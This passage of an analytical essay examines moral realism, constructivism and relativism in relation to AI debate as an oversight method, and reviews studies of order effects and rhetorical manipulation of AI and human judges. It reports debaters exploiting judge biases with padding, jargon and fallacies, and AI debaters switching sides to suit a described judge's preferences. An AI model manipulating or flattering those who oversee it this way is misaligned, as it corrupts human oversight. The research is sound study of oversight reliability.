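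Finally, a standpoint may not settle the question at all. Greif describes Joe, who values both his long-term health and the pleasure of smoking. Whether Joe should give up smoking or give up on his health depends on which value he starts from. Street's solution is to start from the values he holds most deeply. Greif replies that someone who starts elsewhere may be reasoning badly but is still valuing things, so the priority of deeper values can't be part of what valuing is. He also asks how one strong value compares with several weaker ones, as when a lesbian who hasn't come out feels torn between her sexuality on one side and her religion and fear of rejection on the other.

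Street responds that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that the agent is, in an important sense, to be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. According to the handout, this is itself an assumption about what people ought to do, which is what Street hoped to avoid. That objection seems fair, but even a constructivist who openly adds such an assumption can distinguish the doctor's standpoint from the judge's.

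The problem remains for a doctor who cares equally about confidentiality and preventing harm. Schwartz and Velasco suggest that when a person's values rank two options equally, neither is required, though the person still ought to choose one of them. If so, the doctor may tell the sister or stay silent, and the 55 judges who said that she may not tell are wrong. If her values don't rank the options at all, not even as equal, there may be no fact about what she has most reason to do. If there is no such fact, neither side is right, and the minimum of 45 mistaken judges no longer holds because it assumed that one side was.

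## Under moral relativism, when can two opposed verdicts both be correct?

Under Street's constructivism, the doctor's own values settle what she has reason to do. "Appraiser" relativism instead applies the standards of the people judging her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), this view is more common than agent relativism, which applies the standards of the person being judged. Under appraiser relativism, two judges might give opposite verdicts on the same doctor and both be correct. But relativists disagree about exactly whose standard counts, and the number of judges who can be right depends on the answer.

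### Speakers, groups and assessors

Under speaker relativism, a judge who says "the doctor may tell the sister" means roughly "my moral standard permits the doctor to tell the sister". The sentence is true if that judge's standard permits telling her, so opposite verdicts can both be correct if the judges' standards conflict. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, compares moral words with "tall". George can be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison in mind.

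Group relativism judges a verdict by the standard of the judge's group instead of the judge's personal standard. Opposite verdicts can then both be correct if the judges come from groups whose standards conflict, but not if they belong to the same group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a relativist can say that moral truth depends on what a society's fundamental standards imply, and that its members may have misread those implications. Slavery, for example, could be wrong by a society's own standards even while most people there accepted it.

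Harman also holds that someone who judges the doctor by a particular morality presupposes that she accepts it, and that judging her by one she rejects is a misuse of moral language. Opposite verdicts on her therefore usually can't both be true, because the judges presuppose that she accepts different moralities. The exception is a person who accepts two conflicting moralities, such as Antigone, who in Greek tragedy is torn between burying her brother and obeying the king. If the doctor is equally committed to a professional code that demands silence and a religious duty to warn people of danger, both verdicts on her could be true.

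Assessor relativists hold that one judge affirms and the other denies the same claim, which can be true relative to one person's standards and false relative to another's. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel proposes that a person makes a mistake in believing a claim only if the claim is untrue from that person's own perspective. Two judges with different perspectives can therefore give opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

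MacFarlane (2006) argues in *Relativism and Disagreement* that if we judge each person's claim by that person's own standard, we can't explain how people with different standards disagree. Similarly, if you say at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting and I deny it at 3 p.m., we can both be right, but only because we are talking about different times, so we don't disagree. MacFarlane instead judges every claim by the standard of whoever is assessing it, so at most one of two opposite verdicts is accurate from any one assessor's standpoint. He writes about claims that something is delicious, funny or likely, but others have applied the idea to moral claims.

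| View | When "the doctor may tell the sister" is true | When opposite verdicts can both be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker relativism | The speaker's own standard permits it | The judges' standards conflict |
| Group relativism | The standards of the speaker's group permit it | The judges belong to groups with conflicting standards |
| Harman | The morality the speaker is applying permits it, and the doctor accepts that morality | The doctor accepts two conflicting moralities |
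| Kölbel | Relative to each perspective that permits it | The judges have conflicting perspectives |
| MacFarlane | Relative to each assessor whose standard permits it | Never, from any one assessor's standpoint |

### At most 85 correct verdicts

Suppose each priority on the questionnaire is a complete moral standard that gives one answer about the sister. Of the 50 judges who put confidentiality first, 45 said no and 5 said yes. They share a standard, so at most 45 of them are right. By the same reasoning, at most 40 of the 50 who put preventing harm first are right. So at most 85 of the 100 verdicts are correct, even though each group has its own right answer.

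The total of correct verdicts reaches 85 only if the majority in each group applied its standard correctly. If the standard that puts confidentiality first makes an exception for serious hereditary diseases, the 45 judges who said no misapplied it. Only the other 5 in their group are right, and the total drops to 45.

Under relativism, both judges can be correct in many of the disagreements on this panel, but not all. The panel split 55 to 45, which makes 2,475 pairs of judges who gave opposite verdicts. In 1,800 of those pairs, a judge who puts confidentiality first said no and one who puts preventing harm first said yes, so both can be correct. In the other 675 pairs, about 27% of the total, at least one judge went against their own standard.

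These figures fit speaker relativism, group relativism and Kölbel's rule. On MacFarlane's rule, the number of accurate verdicts depends on which value the observer puts first, and no observer would count 85. An observer who puts confidentiality first would count all 55 noes as accurate, including the ten from judges who put preventing harm first, while one who puts preventing harm first would count the 45 yeses.

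### Which standards can be correct?

The limit is 85 only if the judges have just two standards between them. If the five dissenters who put confidentiality first had a third standard, with an exception for close relatives, they could be right too, and the limit would rise to 90. If every judge had a different standard, all 100 could be right.

Harman allows for a very wide range of standards. He is inclined to think that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain, and that this isn't because they are ignorant, irrational or mentally ill. On his view, the moral demand not to kill doesn't apply to them.

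The philosopher David Wong sets stricter limits. In *Making An Effort To Understand*, he describes morality as a cultural invention that helps people cooperate and order their own conflicting motives. Some norms would do this badly. For example, most people have strong self-interested motives, so a workable morality has to restrain self-interest while leaving some room for it. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong concludes that every adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good and must support personal relationships such as those within families.

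On Wong's view, a moral claim is true for a group if the norms the group has accepted support it and stay within these limits. Many different moralities can meet this condition. Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, calls this a "bounded plurality" of true moralities.

People who reach opposed verdicts may differ mainly in how they rank values they share. Wong cites a 1992 study by Miller and Bersoff, who asked Americans and Indians about stealing a train ticket when that was the only way to get to a best friend's wedding. All the Americans said stealing it would be wrong, while most of the Indians said it was morally required. When lives were at stake, both groups tended to put justice ahead of personal obligations.

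In the doctor case, both priorities on the questionnaire would probably fall within Wong's limits. Patients need to trust doctors, and relatives need protection from disease, so a society could cooperate well while putting either first. But suppose another 20 judges came from a group whose only rule for doctors is to do whatever pays best, and said that the doctor may tell the sister because the doctor could charge for the information. That rule gives patients nothing in return for their trust, so the verdict wouldn't be correct just because the group accepts the rule.

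Someone who believes in a single true morality could accept much of this. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article points out that one morality might permit two different actions in some circumstances. If it permitted the doctor either to tell the sister or to stay silent, "the doctor may tell her" would be true for everyone, and all 55 judges who said no would be wrong. Wong replies that the universal limits leave too much open, so a group's own priorities have to settle the rest.

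The limits are also open to dispute. The same review notes that Mahayana Buddhists believe everyone can overcome self-interest completely, so they might reject Wong's claim that an adequate morality must make room for self-interest.

It can also be unclear which group's standards apply to a judge. The reviewer imagines a few Confucian families in the United States who disagree with its prevailing individualism. Their values seem mistaken by American norms but are correct by Confucian norms, and the families belong to both groups. The reviewer thinks Wong needs to say more about what makes a moral claim true for such people. Giving each person a separate standard would solve the problem but abandon the idea that members of a group share a standard.

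### Are the judges talking past each other?

Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the two artists' work well, and it seems possible that neither is mistaken.

But a short argument appears to rule this out. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. If believing something untrue is always a mistake, one of them has made a mistake. The argument also applies to two judges who disagree about the doctor.

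Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, accepts that only one side can be right but denies that the other must be to blame for its error. Speaker relativists say instead that Olivia and Felicity aren't disagreeing, since each is reporting her own taste. Critics object that this turns real disputes into misunderstandings. MacFarlane notes that if I say "my name is John" and you reply "my name is not John", we haven't disagreed about anything. Under speaker relativism, judges with different standards who give opposite verdicts on the doctor don't seem to be disagreeing either.

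Speaker relativism also has trouble explaining what happens when someone changes their mind. Kölbel imagines thinking on Monday that Matisse is better, looking at more paintings on Tuesday, and deciding on Wednesday that he was wrong. If Monday's belief was only about what he preferred on Monday, it was true, and he has nothing to correct. Likewise, a judge who adopted a new standard after a debate couldn't truthfully say their earlier verdict had been wrong.

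Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, contrasts two conversations. In one, someone says that football players may punch the ball and someone else denies it, but the first means Australian football and the second means soccer. Their disagreement ends once they realize this. In the other conversation, one person rejects assisted euthanasia because human life is sacred, and the other defends it because it reduces suffering and respects autonomy. Robinson thinks these two may mean different things by "right", in which case their claims don't logically contradict each other. But explaining what they mean doesn't end their dispute.

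One way to restore the disagreement is to suppose that the speakers believe they share a standard. Harman says that relativists who argue about cruelty to animals presuppose that they are applying the same morality, though they may discover that they aren't. The philosopher Keith DeRose similarly suggests that everyone in a conversation about knowledge claims shares one standard for them. MacFarlane objects that people can disagree without being in the same conversation. An adult who overhears children calling a joke funny can think they are wrong. Judges who vote separately and never meet also have no conversation in which to establish a common standard.

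On MacFarlane's account, people can disagree even when their standards differ, because one accepts a claim that the other rejects. He explains this by saying that a speaker whose assertion is challenged must show that it is accurate or withdraw it. A judge who puts preventing harm first can challenge the claim that the doctor must stay silent, and a judge who puts confidentiality first can defend it. Each will find their own case convincing, and they may never agree unless one of them changes standards.

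MacFarlane suggests that arguments about what is funny or delicious serve to bring people's tastes closer together, which they tend to do because people find controversy uncomfortable. If moral arguments work the same way, an AI debate that brings judges to one verdict may have changed their standards without correcting any mistake.

Critics doubt that this is enough for real disagreement. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* (2014) objects that a faultless disagreement never gives either side a reason to revise its belief, as ordinary disagreements sometimes do. The objection seems strongest when judges know that their standards differ. Real judges rarely know this, and a judge who learns that most people with the same standard reached the opposite verdict has a reason to reconsider.

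Relativists can also say that the disagreement is between people's attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some relativists have borrowed this idea from philosophers who deny that moral convictions are beliefs. People can disagree by wanting things that can't both happen, even if everything they say is true. LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* gives the example of the Kikuyu and the Mbuti, who may each speak truly about female circumcision by their own morality but still disagree about how to treat young women. Similarly, a hospital can't both allow the doctor to tell the sister and forbid it. But if attitudes explain the whole dispute, relativists may have little reason left to insist that moral convictions are beliefs.

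Both replies imply that a split panel can reflect a real conflict even if no judge has made a mistake. Finding that the judges have different standards would explain the split, but it wouldn't settle what the hospital should do.

### What the instructions ask the judges

An experimenter's instructions can influence whose standard the judges apply. If the experimenter tells each judge to "decide by your own values", the question is about that judge's values. Even a moral realist can agree that judges with different values should sometimes answer it differently.

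Judges told to "decide by the values of this community" all answer the same question, as they did when asked about the doctor's own reasons. If the community's values settle the matter, at most 55 verdicts are correct, whichever view of morality is true. Even a judge who puts preventing harm first should say no if the community requires silence.

The experimenter would have to specify which community this is, since the patients at one hospital and the members of a national medical association might have different values. The instruction should also specify whether to follow what most members think about such cases or what their fundamental standards imply, since these can differ.

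"Decide what is right" sounds like the most natural instruction, but its meaning depends on the philosophical dispute.

| Instruction | Most verdicts that could be correct | What a split along the judges' own priorities suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Decide by your own values" | 85 with two shared standards, 100 with a separate one for each judge | Judges are applying different values, as the instruction asks |
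| "Decide by the values of this community" | 55 | Judges are substituting their own values for the community's |
| "Decide what is right" | 55 if one answer holds for everyone, 85 if each of the two groups has its own | Error if moral realism is true, but possibly no error under relativism |

Judges may also differ in what they understand "right" to mean. Wong describes studies in which the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked students whether certain moral beliefs were true or false. Most thought so about opening fire on a crowd, and 68% said both that there was a correct answer and that anyone who disagreed with theirs was mistaken. Far fewer called beliefs about assisted death (8%) or abortion (2%) true or false. When told to decide what is right in the doctor case, some judges might therefore look for an answer that holds for everyone, while others give their own view.

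Experimenters could test how much judges' own values contribute to disagreement by giving the same debate to two similar panels, asking one to judge by its members' own values and the other by the community's. If the first panel split 55 to 45 and the second split 95 to 5, the first panel's disagreement would probably come from its members' values, since the second panel largely agreed after reading the same arguments. If both panels split 55 to 45, the second may have misunderstood or ignored the community's values.

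A developer who trains an AI system on the verdicts needs to separate those given under different instructions, as with the questions about the doctor's reasons and the judge's own reasons.

### Does relativism make a debate untestable?

If a verdict only has to be correct by somebody's standard, it can seem that no verdict could show that a debate had gone wrong, because a relativist could look for a standard that supported whatever the judge decided.

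But a verdict has to be correct by the relevant standard, which might be the judge's own or that of a named group. If experimenters identify this standard before the debate, they can use it to make predictions that can fail. Suppose a judge says in advance that doctors must keep secrets unless someone's life is at risk. The judge should then say that the doctor must not tell the sister if the disease causes only mild hearing loss, but may tell her if it is fatal without early treatment. If the judge gives the opposite answer in both cases after hearing the debates, both verdicts are wrong by that standard, even if they are correct by someone else's.

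Experimenters can test the debate procedure in the same way. They might find that 90 of 100 judges follow their recorded standards when they decide without a debate, but only 70 do after hearing one. Unless the debate changed the judges' standards, it made them worse at applying those standards.

The charge of untestability would be fair if the experimenters adjusted the standards after seeing the verdicts. They could then rescue any failed prediction by adding an exception for sisters, or by deciding that the dissenting judges belong to a different group. They therefore need to record the standard and each judge's group before seeing the verdicts. The standard also has to be specific, because a rule such as "do what seems best in the circumstances" is compatible with any verdict.

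Successful predictions would not prove relativism, because a realist can also expect people to follow the standards they hold, while thinking that some of those standards are wrong. On MacFarlane's view, two developers with different standards could score the same debate differently, one finding 55% of the verdicts accurate and the other 45%. Each developer could still tell whether a change to the procedure had made the debate better or worse by their own standard, by checking whether their score went up or down.

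## How often does a verdict change when the arguments are put in another order?

An experimenter can print the same arguments in reverse order, which changes only their position. The experimenter can instead let a different side speak last, which also gives that side a reply the opponent can't answer.

Suppose the doctor debate were sequential and the side arguing for silence spoke second. In the last round it could argue that the doctor should first try to persuade the patient, and the other side would have no turn left to respond. If the judge then sided with silence, the reason might be that the argument came last, or that it was good and nobody answered it. A judge who rereads fixed arguments in reverse order has the same information both times, so a changed verdict can come only from the order or from chance.

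### The last word in debates about moral dilemmas

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates in both formats on the same questions. They started with 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested matters of opinion. In one scenario, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The four models that later served as debaters answered every question several times, including in reworded form. The researchers dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, leaving 145 questions. This may have removed some of the closest dilemmas, where order might matter most.

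Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates, in which each side spoke three times. The researchers could change the order of only the simultaneous arguments, so they reran each sequential debate with the other model opening.

Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so a judge unaffected by speaking order would pick the second speaker about 145 times. The second speaker would win 163 or more debates (56%) by chance only about one time in fifty. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won more than 56% of the debates. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76% of the debates.

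The second speaker's advantage probably wasn't very large. On average, the judge took the same side of a question in 85.9% of its sequential verdicts. If each side spoke second equally often, a judge who always gave the same answer would pick the second speaker half the time. The 14.1% of verdicts that went the other way could raise that share by at most 14 points, to about 64%.

But the sides may not have spoken second equally often. Before each sequential debate, the opening model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would favor, but they rarely switched without a description.

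The real judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. So the opening model had often given up its own position to suit a fictional judge, and the second speaker defended the other side. Carro and colleagues also found that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. If the second speaker and the judge shared the opener's original view, the second speaker had an easier side as well as the last word. Rerunning the debate with the other model choosing its side and speaking first wouldn't fix this if both models chose the same side.

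For the simultaneous debates, the researchers averaged the verdicts over both orders and did not report how often a verdict changed with the order. None of the 145 questions got the same answer in all 24 verdicts from these debates, while some did in all 12 verdicts from the sequential debates. Order effects could explain this difference, but 24 verdicts are also less likely than 12 to be unanimous by chance.

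### Four detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested human judges on detective stories with known culprits (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters took turns describing the scene, arguing and rebutting, so the side that opened never had the last word. Each of the 369 judges saw one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

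Human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the 72 cases where neither debater used a deliberate rhetorical trick, at 75% against 32%. The judges seem to have favored the first speaker, even though the second speaker had the last word. Carro and colleagues found the opposite with an AI judge.

The weakness is that there were only four stories, and the correct side always opened in two of them and the wrong side in the other two. The table shows how often judges found the culprit in each story, among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analyzed. The last column is calculated from the others.

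| Story | Side that spoke first | Judges who were right | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Correct | 72% | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Correct | 66% | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Wrong | 51% | 49% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Wrong | 29% | 71% |

The correct side spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest. That order may have made them easier, or they may have been easier anyway. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's high heels left marks in the carpet, and 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence got it right. In *The Missing Briefcase*, judges had to work out which train porter was a famous criminal from details such as his manners and his well-pressed uniform. Judges of the two harder stories cited physical evidence only three times in total.

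Liu and colleagues calculate that chance would produce the gap between 63% and 41% less than one time in a thousand. Their calculation treats the 369 judges as separate tests of speaking order, but the order varied only between stories. If order made no difference and the researchers had picked two of the four stories at random for the correct side to open, they would have had a one-in-six chance of picking the two easiest. The first speaker won over most judges in three of the four stories, including one where the first speaker was wrong. This is weak evidence that speaking first helps. A better test would hold two debates on each story, with a different side opening each time.

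The same experiment gives firmer evidence about rhetoric. In most debates, one debater used a technique meant to exploit a bias, such as padding the argument, adding jargon or using a logical fallacy. The researchers applied every technique to both sides of every story, so differences between the stories largely cancel out. The first speaker won over 66.9% of judges when using a technique, and 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift toward the side using the technique was half that difference, or 8.6 points, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

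None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so ordinary padding or jargon might have less effect.

### AI judges that read both orders

Experimenters can show an AI model the same arguments in both orders without the model remembering its first reading, so it is easy to measure how often the verdict changes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The original judges had disagreed in every case, so, as with many moral questions, there was no uncontroversial answer. AI advocates wrote each party's argument separately, so the researchers could reverse the order without breaking up a conversation.

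Reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials across 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and highest for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. It was 14% or 17% for GPT-5.1 and 16% or 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed. All of these trials paired the strongest advocate with the weakest, so the rates might be higher for evenly matched arguments.

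Averages can hide order effects. GPT-5-nano picked the party presented first 51.3% of the time, close to half, yet most of its verdicts depended on the order. The changes toward the first party and toward the second nearly canceled out, as they did in the invented doctor case.

Some verdicts would have changed even if the arguments had stayed in the same order. To check for this, Suttle and Lillis asked the models to decide the cases repeatedly with no arguments, and compared how often each model gave its most common answer. They conclude that order affects verdicts beyond ordinary inconsistency, which seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the higher reasoning setting, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two readings of the same text would disagree at most 6% of the time, well below the 18% of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed.

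The conclusion is less secure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the higher setting it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, and at that rate two readings could disagree up to 15% of the time by chance. Chance alone could therefore explain its 11% flip rate. The best comparison would have each model reread the same arguments in the same order.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found similar flip rates in a different task. Four AI judges compared pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The researchers had made the summaries nearly equal in length. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. If one summary in each pair is better, a 53% flip rate means that DeepSeek picked it at most 73.5% of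 the time across both orders.

The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. When the article came first, DeepSeek picked whichever summary was first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever was second for only 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. Most of the judges favored whichever summary was next to the article. Moving the article can therefore make a model that seems to prefer the first summary prefer the second instead.

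Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. Here too, chance explains part of the flip rate for some models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed between 11% and 15% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, while DeepSeek changed about 4%.

More capable models also flip, even when one answer is clearly meant to be better. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiments from published machine learning papers with copies that each had one deliberate flaw. Models read each pair in both orders and picked the sounder version. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Its flip rate, the share of pairs it got right in exactly one order, was therefore about 46%. The same calculation gives roughly 14% to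 20% for the strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

These rates are probably higher than for typical pairs, because the researchers removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders. When a model was right in only one order, the sound design usually came first in that order.

Guessing doesn't explain most of these cases. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. Ebadian and colleagues give an example of a model that criticized a choice in one order and praised the same choice in the other. A sensible explanation is therefore not good evidence that a model would give the same verdict if the order of the arguments were reversed.

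### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Order also affects people's moral judgments, even those of experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside academia. Participants judged pairs of related cases, and the researchers varied which case came first.

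Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Many people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the person. People who consider pushing first tend to judge the two cases more alike, mostly because they are less willing to accept diverting the trolley.

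The philosophers showed order effects about as large as those in the other two groups. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterward, such as the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect but not as a means. A philosopher might therefore have defended a verdict with a principle that seemed attractive partly because of the order.

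In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects in philosophers. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected.

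These experiments suggest that choosing expert judges, or asking judges to think harder, won't necessarily remove order effects from moral debates. But they are only a rough baseline for debate. The researchers changed the order of two cases, not of two arguments about one case, and considering one case can give someone a reason to see the next differently.

Experiments that compare groups of people who saw different orders don't measure the flip rate, which is the share of people whose answer would change with the order. If 70% of one group accepts an action and 50% of a similar group accepts it in the other order, order would change the answers of at least 20% of people. The share could be much higher if some people would change in each direction. Experimenters can't easily show one person both orders, because the person will remember the first reading and may repeat the earlier answer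 to seem consistent.

### Why one correction doesn't fit every format

Judges favor the first argument in some experiments and a later one in others, so an experimenter can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount from the results.

| Experiment | Judges | What changed | Size of the effect | Position favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, moral dilemmas and opinions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Which debater spoke last | Second speaker won more than 56% in five of six pairings | Last |
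| Liu and colleagues, detective stories | 369 people | Which side opened, but only between stories | 63% right against 41% | First, if the stories were equally hard |
| Suttle and Lillis, legal cases | 20 AI judges | Printed order | 11% to 58% of verdicts changed | First for two judges, second for five, neither clearly for 13 |
| Zarei and colleagues, summaries | Four AI judges | Printed order | 24% to 53% changed | Usually the one next to the article |
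| Ebadian and colleagues, research designs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Printed order | About 46% changed | First |

A correction for order bias has to match the judge. In the 2026 science debates of Carro and colleagues, small models favored the first argument but Claude Sonnet 4 didn't. The correction also has to match the format of the debate and the layout of the page. If an experimenter measured DeepSeek's preference with the article at the top and then moved it to the bottom, the old correction would make the bias worse.

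Even a well-matched correction for order fixes only the total number of wins for each side. GPT-5-nano favored the first party by about one point, so subtracting that point would change almost nothing, and 58% of its verdicts would still depend on the order. Showing each order to half of a panel has the same limitation, because it can balance the totals without making any single verdict more reliable.

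In a sequential debate, a correction for speaking order could also penalize good arguments. Suppose the second speaker wins 60% of debates. Some of those wins may come from judges who overvalue whatever they read last, and others from replies that exposed a mistake. Taking ten points away from the second speaker in every debate would treat both kinds of win as bias.

Experimenters can avoid comparing positions by having the judge score each side alone. Ebadian and colleagues tried this with research designs, and every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate than when it compared the two designs directly. In a debate, scoring each side alone would also make it harder for the judge to see whether one side had answered the other.

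Zarei and colleagues let their judges declare a tie, and had them assess each summary in writing before comparing the two on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. But much of the new consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both for only 9% to 29%.

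## Can any of these views excuse a verdict that depends on order?

Suppose a judge of the doctor case says the doctor may not tell the sister, then reads the same arguments in reverse order and says the doctor may. If the question has a definite answer and the judge's values haven't changed, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. This is true under moral realism, Humean constructivism and moral relativism, because none of them makes the answer depend on which argument someone reads first.

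For a realist, the moral facts concern the patient, the sister and the doctor, and swapping the order of the debaters' arguments changes none of them. For a constructivist, the answer follows from the doctor's values or the judge's, depending on the question, and those values are the same in either order. A relativist's moral standard may include detailed rules about confidentiality, but it is unlikely to include one about which debater's argument comes first. The order of events within a case can matter, for instance if the doctor promised silence before she learned of the sister's risk, but rearranging the arguments doesn't change what the doctor did.

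Relativists can say that two judges with different standards are both right when they disagree, but they can't say the same about one judge whose verdict changes with the order, because that judge applies the same standard both times.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes a similar principle about what people should believe, which he calls the commutativity of evidence: if two people have the same total evidence, the order in which they acquired it makes no difference to what they can reasonably believe. Suppose two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, and someone always believes whichever one they ask first. Their belief could then depend on which authority's office is closer to their home.

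Someone who wants to defend the judge or the debate has to show that the argument doesn't apply, perhaps because the question has no definite answer, the judge's values changed, the judge had different evidence the second time, or the judge has a good reason to favor one position.

### When the question has no definite answer

All three views allow that some questions have no definite answer. The moral facts may be indeterminate, the relevant person's values may not settle the question, or the moral standard may not cover it.

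Whether a tie excuses a changed verdict depends on how the experimenter words the question. If telling the sister and staying silent are equally good, a judge asked what the doctor *should* do can pick either one each time without making a mistake. But the debate was about whether she *may* tell the sister, and if the options are tied, the answer is yes. The excuse works better if the two options can't be compared at all, because then there may be no right answer.

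If indeterminacy explains the changes, they should occur mainly in close cases. It can't excuse a judge who also changes sides when the patient has given the doctor permission to tell the sister. Judges who can answer "there is no definite answer" should choose that answer where they would otherwise change their verdicts.

Experimenters could also make one option slightly better, for example by adding that the sister would get her test results a week sooner. If the two options were exactly tied before, this should settle what the doctor ought to do, and the verdict should no longer depend on order. The improvement may not settle it if the options can't be compared.

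If a moral question has no determinate answer, a judge can be excused for giving a verdict that depends on the order of the arguments. That doesn't justify using a protocol in which the judge has to pick a winner. If the judge leans toward whichever argument comes first, the experimenter decides the verdict by choosing the order, and the result looks the same as a verdict on a question that does have an answer.

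A debate can avoid a verdict that depends on order by letting debaters argue that a question is unanswerable. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would need to find an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by any advantage of Alaska, including one too different to compare with it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also mentions letting judges declare a tie.

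### When the arguments change what the judge values

The debate might also change a judge's values, and how they change could depend on what the judge heard first. Philosophers call this path dependence.

Path dependence can affect even careful moral reasoning. The systematic reflection that Brink stressed, which fits principles and judgments about cases together, is called the method of reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls proposed it in response to worries about problems such as the "irregularities and distortions" in people's moral judgments. An order effect looks like one of these distortions, so it would be awkward if the method produced order effects too.

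Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found that a verdict can depend on the order in which cases are considered. They simulated groups of ten agents who considered cases one at a time. Each agent had a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and some cases came with an intuition. When the rule and the intuition clashed, the agent could change the rule, make it more or less strict, drop the intuition or come back to the case later. No change to the rule could overturn an earlier decision.

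The same procedure could produce an order effect in the doctor case. Suppose a judge starts with the rule that a doctor may break a confidence if a relative has at least a 50% risk of serious illness. The sister's risk is 40%, and the debater for silence points out that this is below the judge's limit. The debater for telling describes a child with a 30% risk, and the judge feels strongly that a doctor may warn that child.

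| | Argument for silence first | Argument for telling first |
|---|---|---|
| After the first argument | The judge applies the 50% rule and decides against telling the sister | The judge lowers the limit to 30% to allow for the child |
| After the second argument | Allowing for the child would overturn the decision about the sister, so the judge drops the feeling about the child | The 50% limit is no longer the judge's rule, and the sister's 40% is above the new one |
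| Verdict on the sister | No | Yes |

Both final positions are consistent. In each case, the judge started with the same rule and the same feeling about the child, and read the same arguments.

In the simulation, agents with the same starting rule, intuitions and order of cases could still end up with different rules, because they resolved clashes between the rule and their intuitions differently. They diverged even more when they saw the cases in different orders. They also diverged more when they had more intuitions, since each one could clash with the rule and force a choice.

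But the ban on overturning earlier decisions helps to create this path dependence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter included it to ensure that every agent reached an equilibrium. A person who hears about the child second could reconsider the sister, and might then reach the same verdict whichever they heard about first. The simulation shows that order can affect agents who reason consistently, but not how often it affects people who can change their minds.

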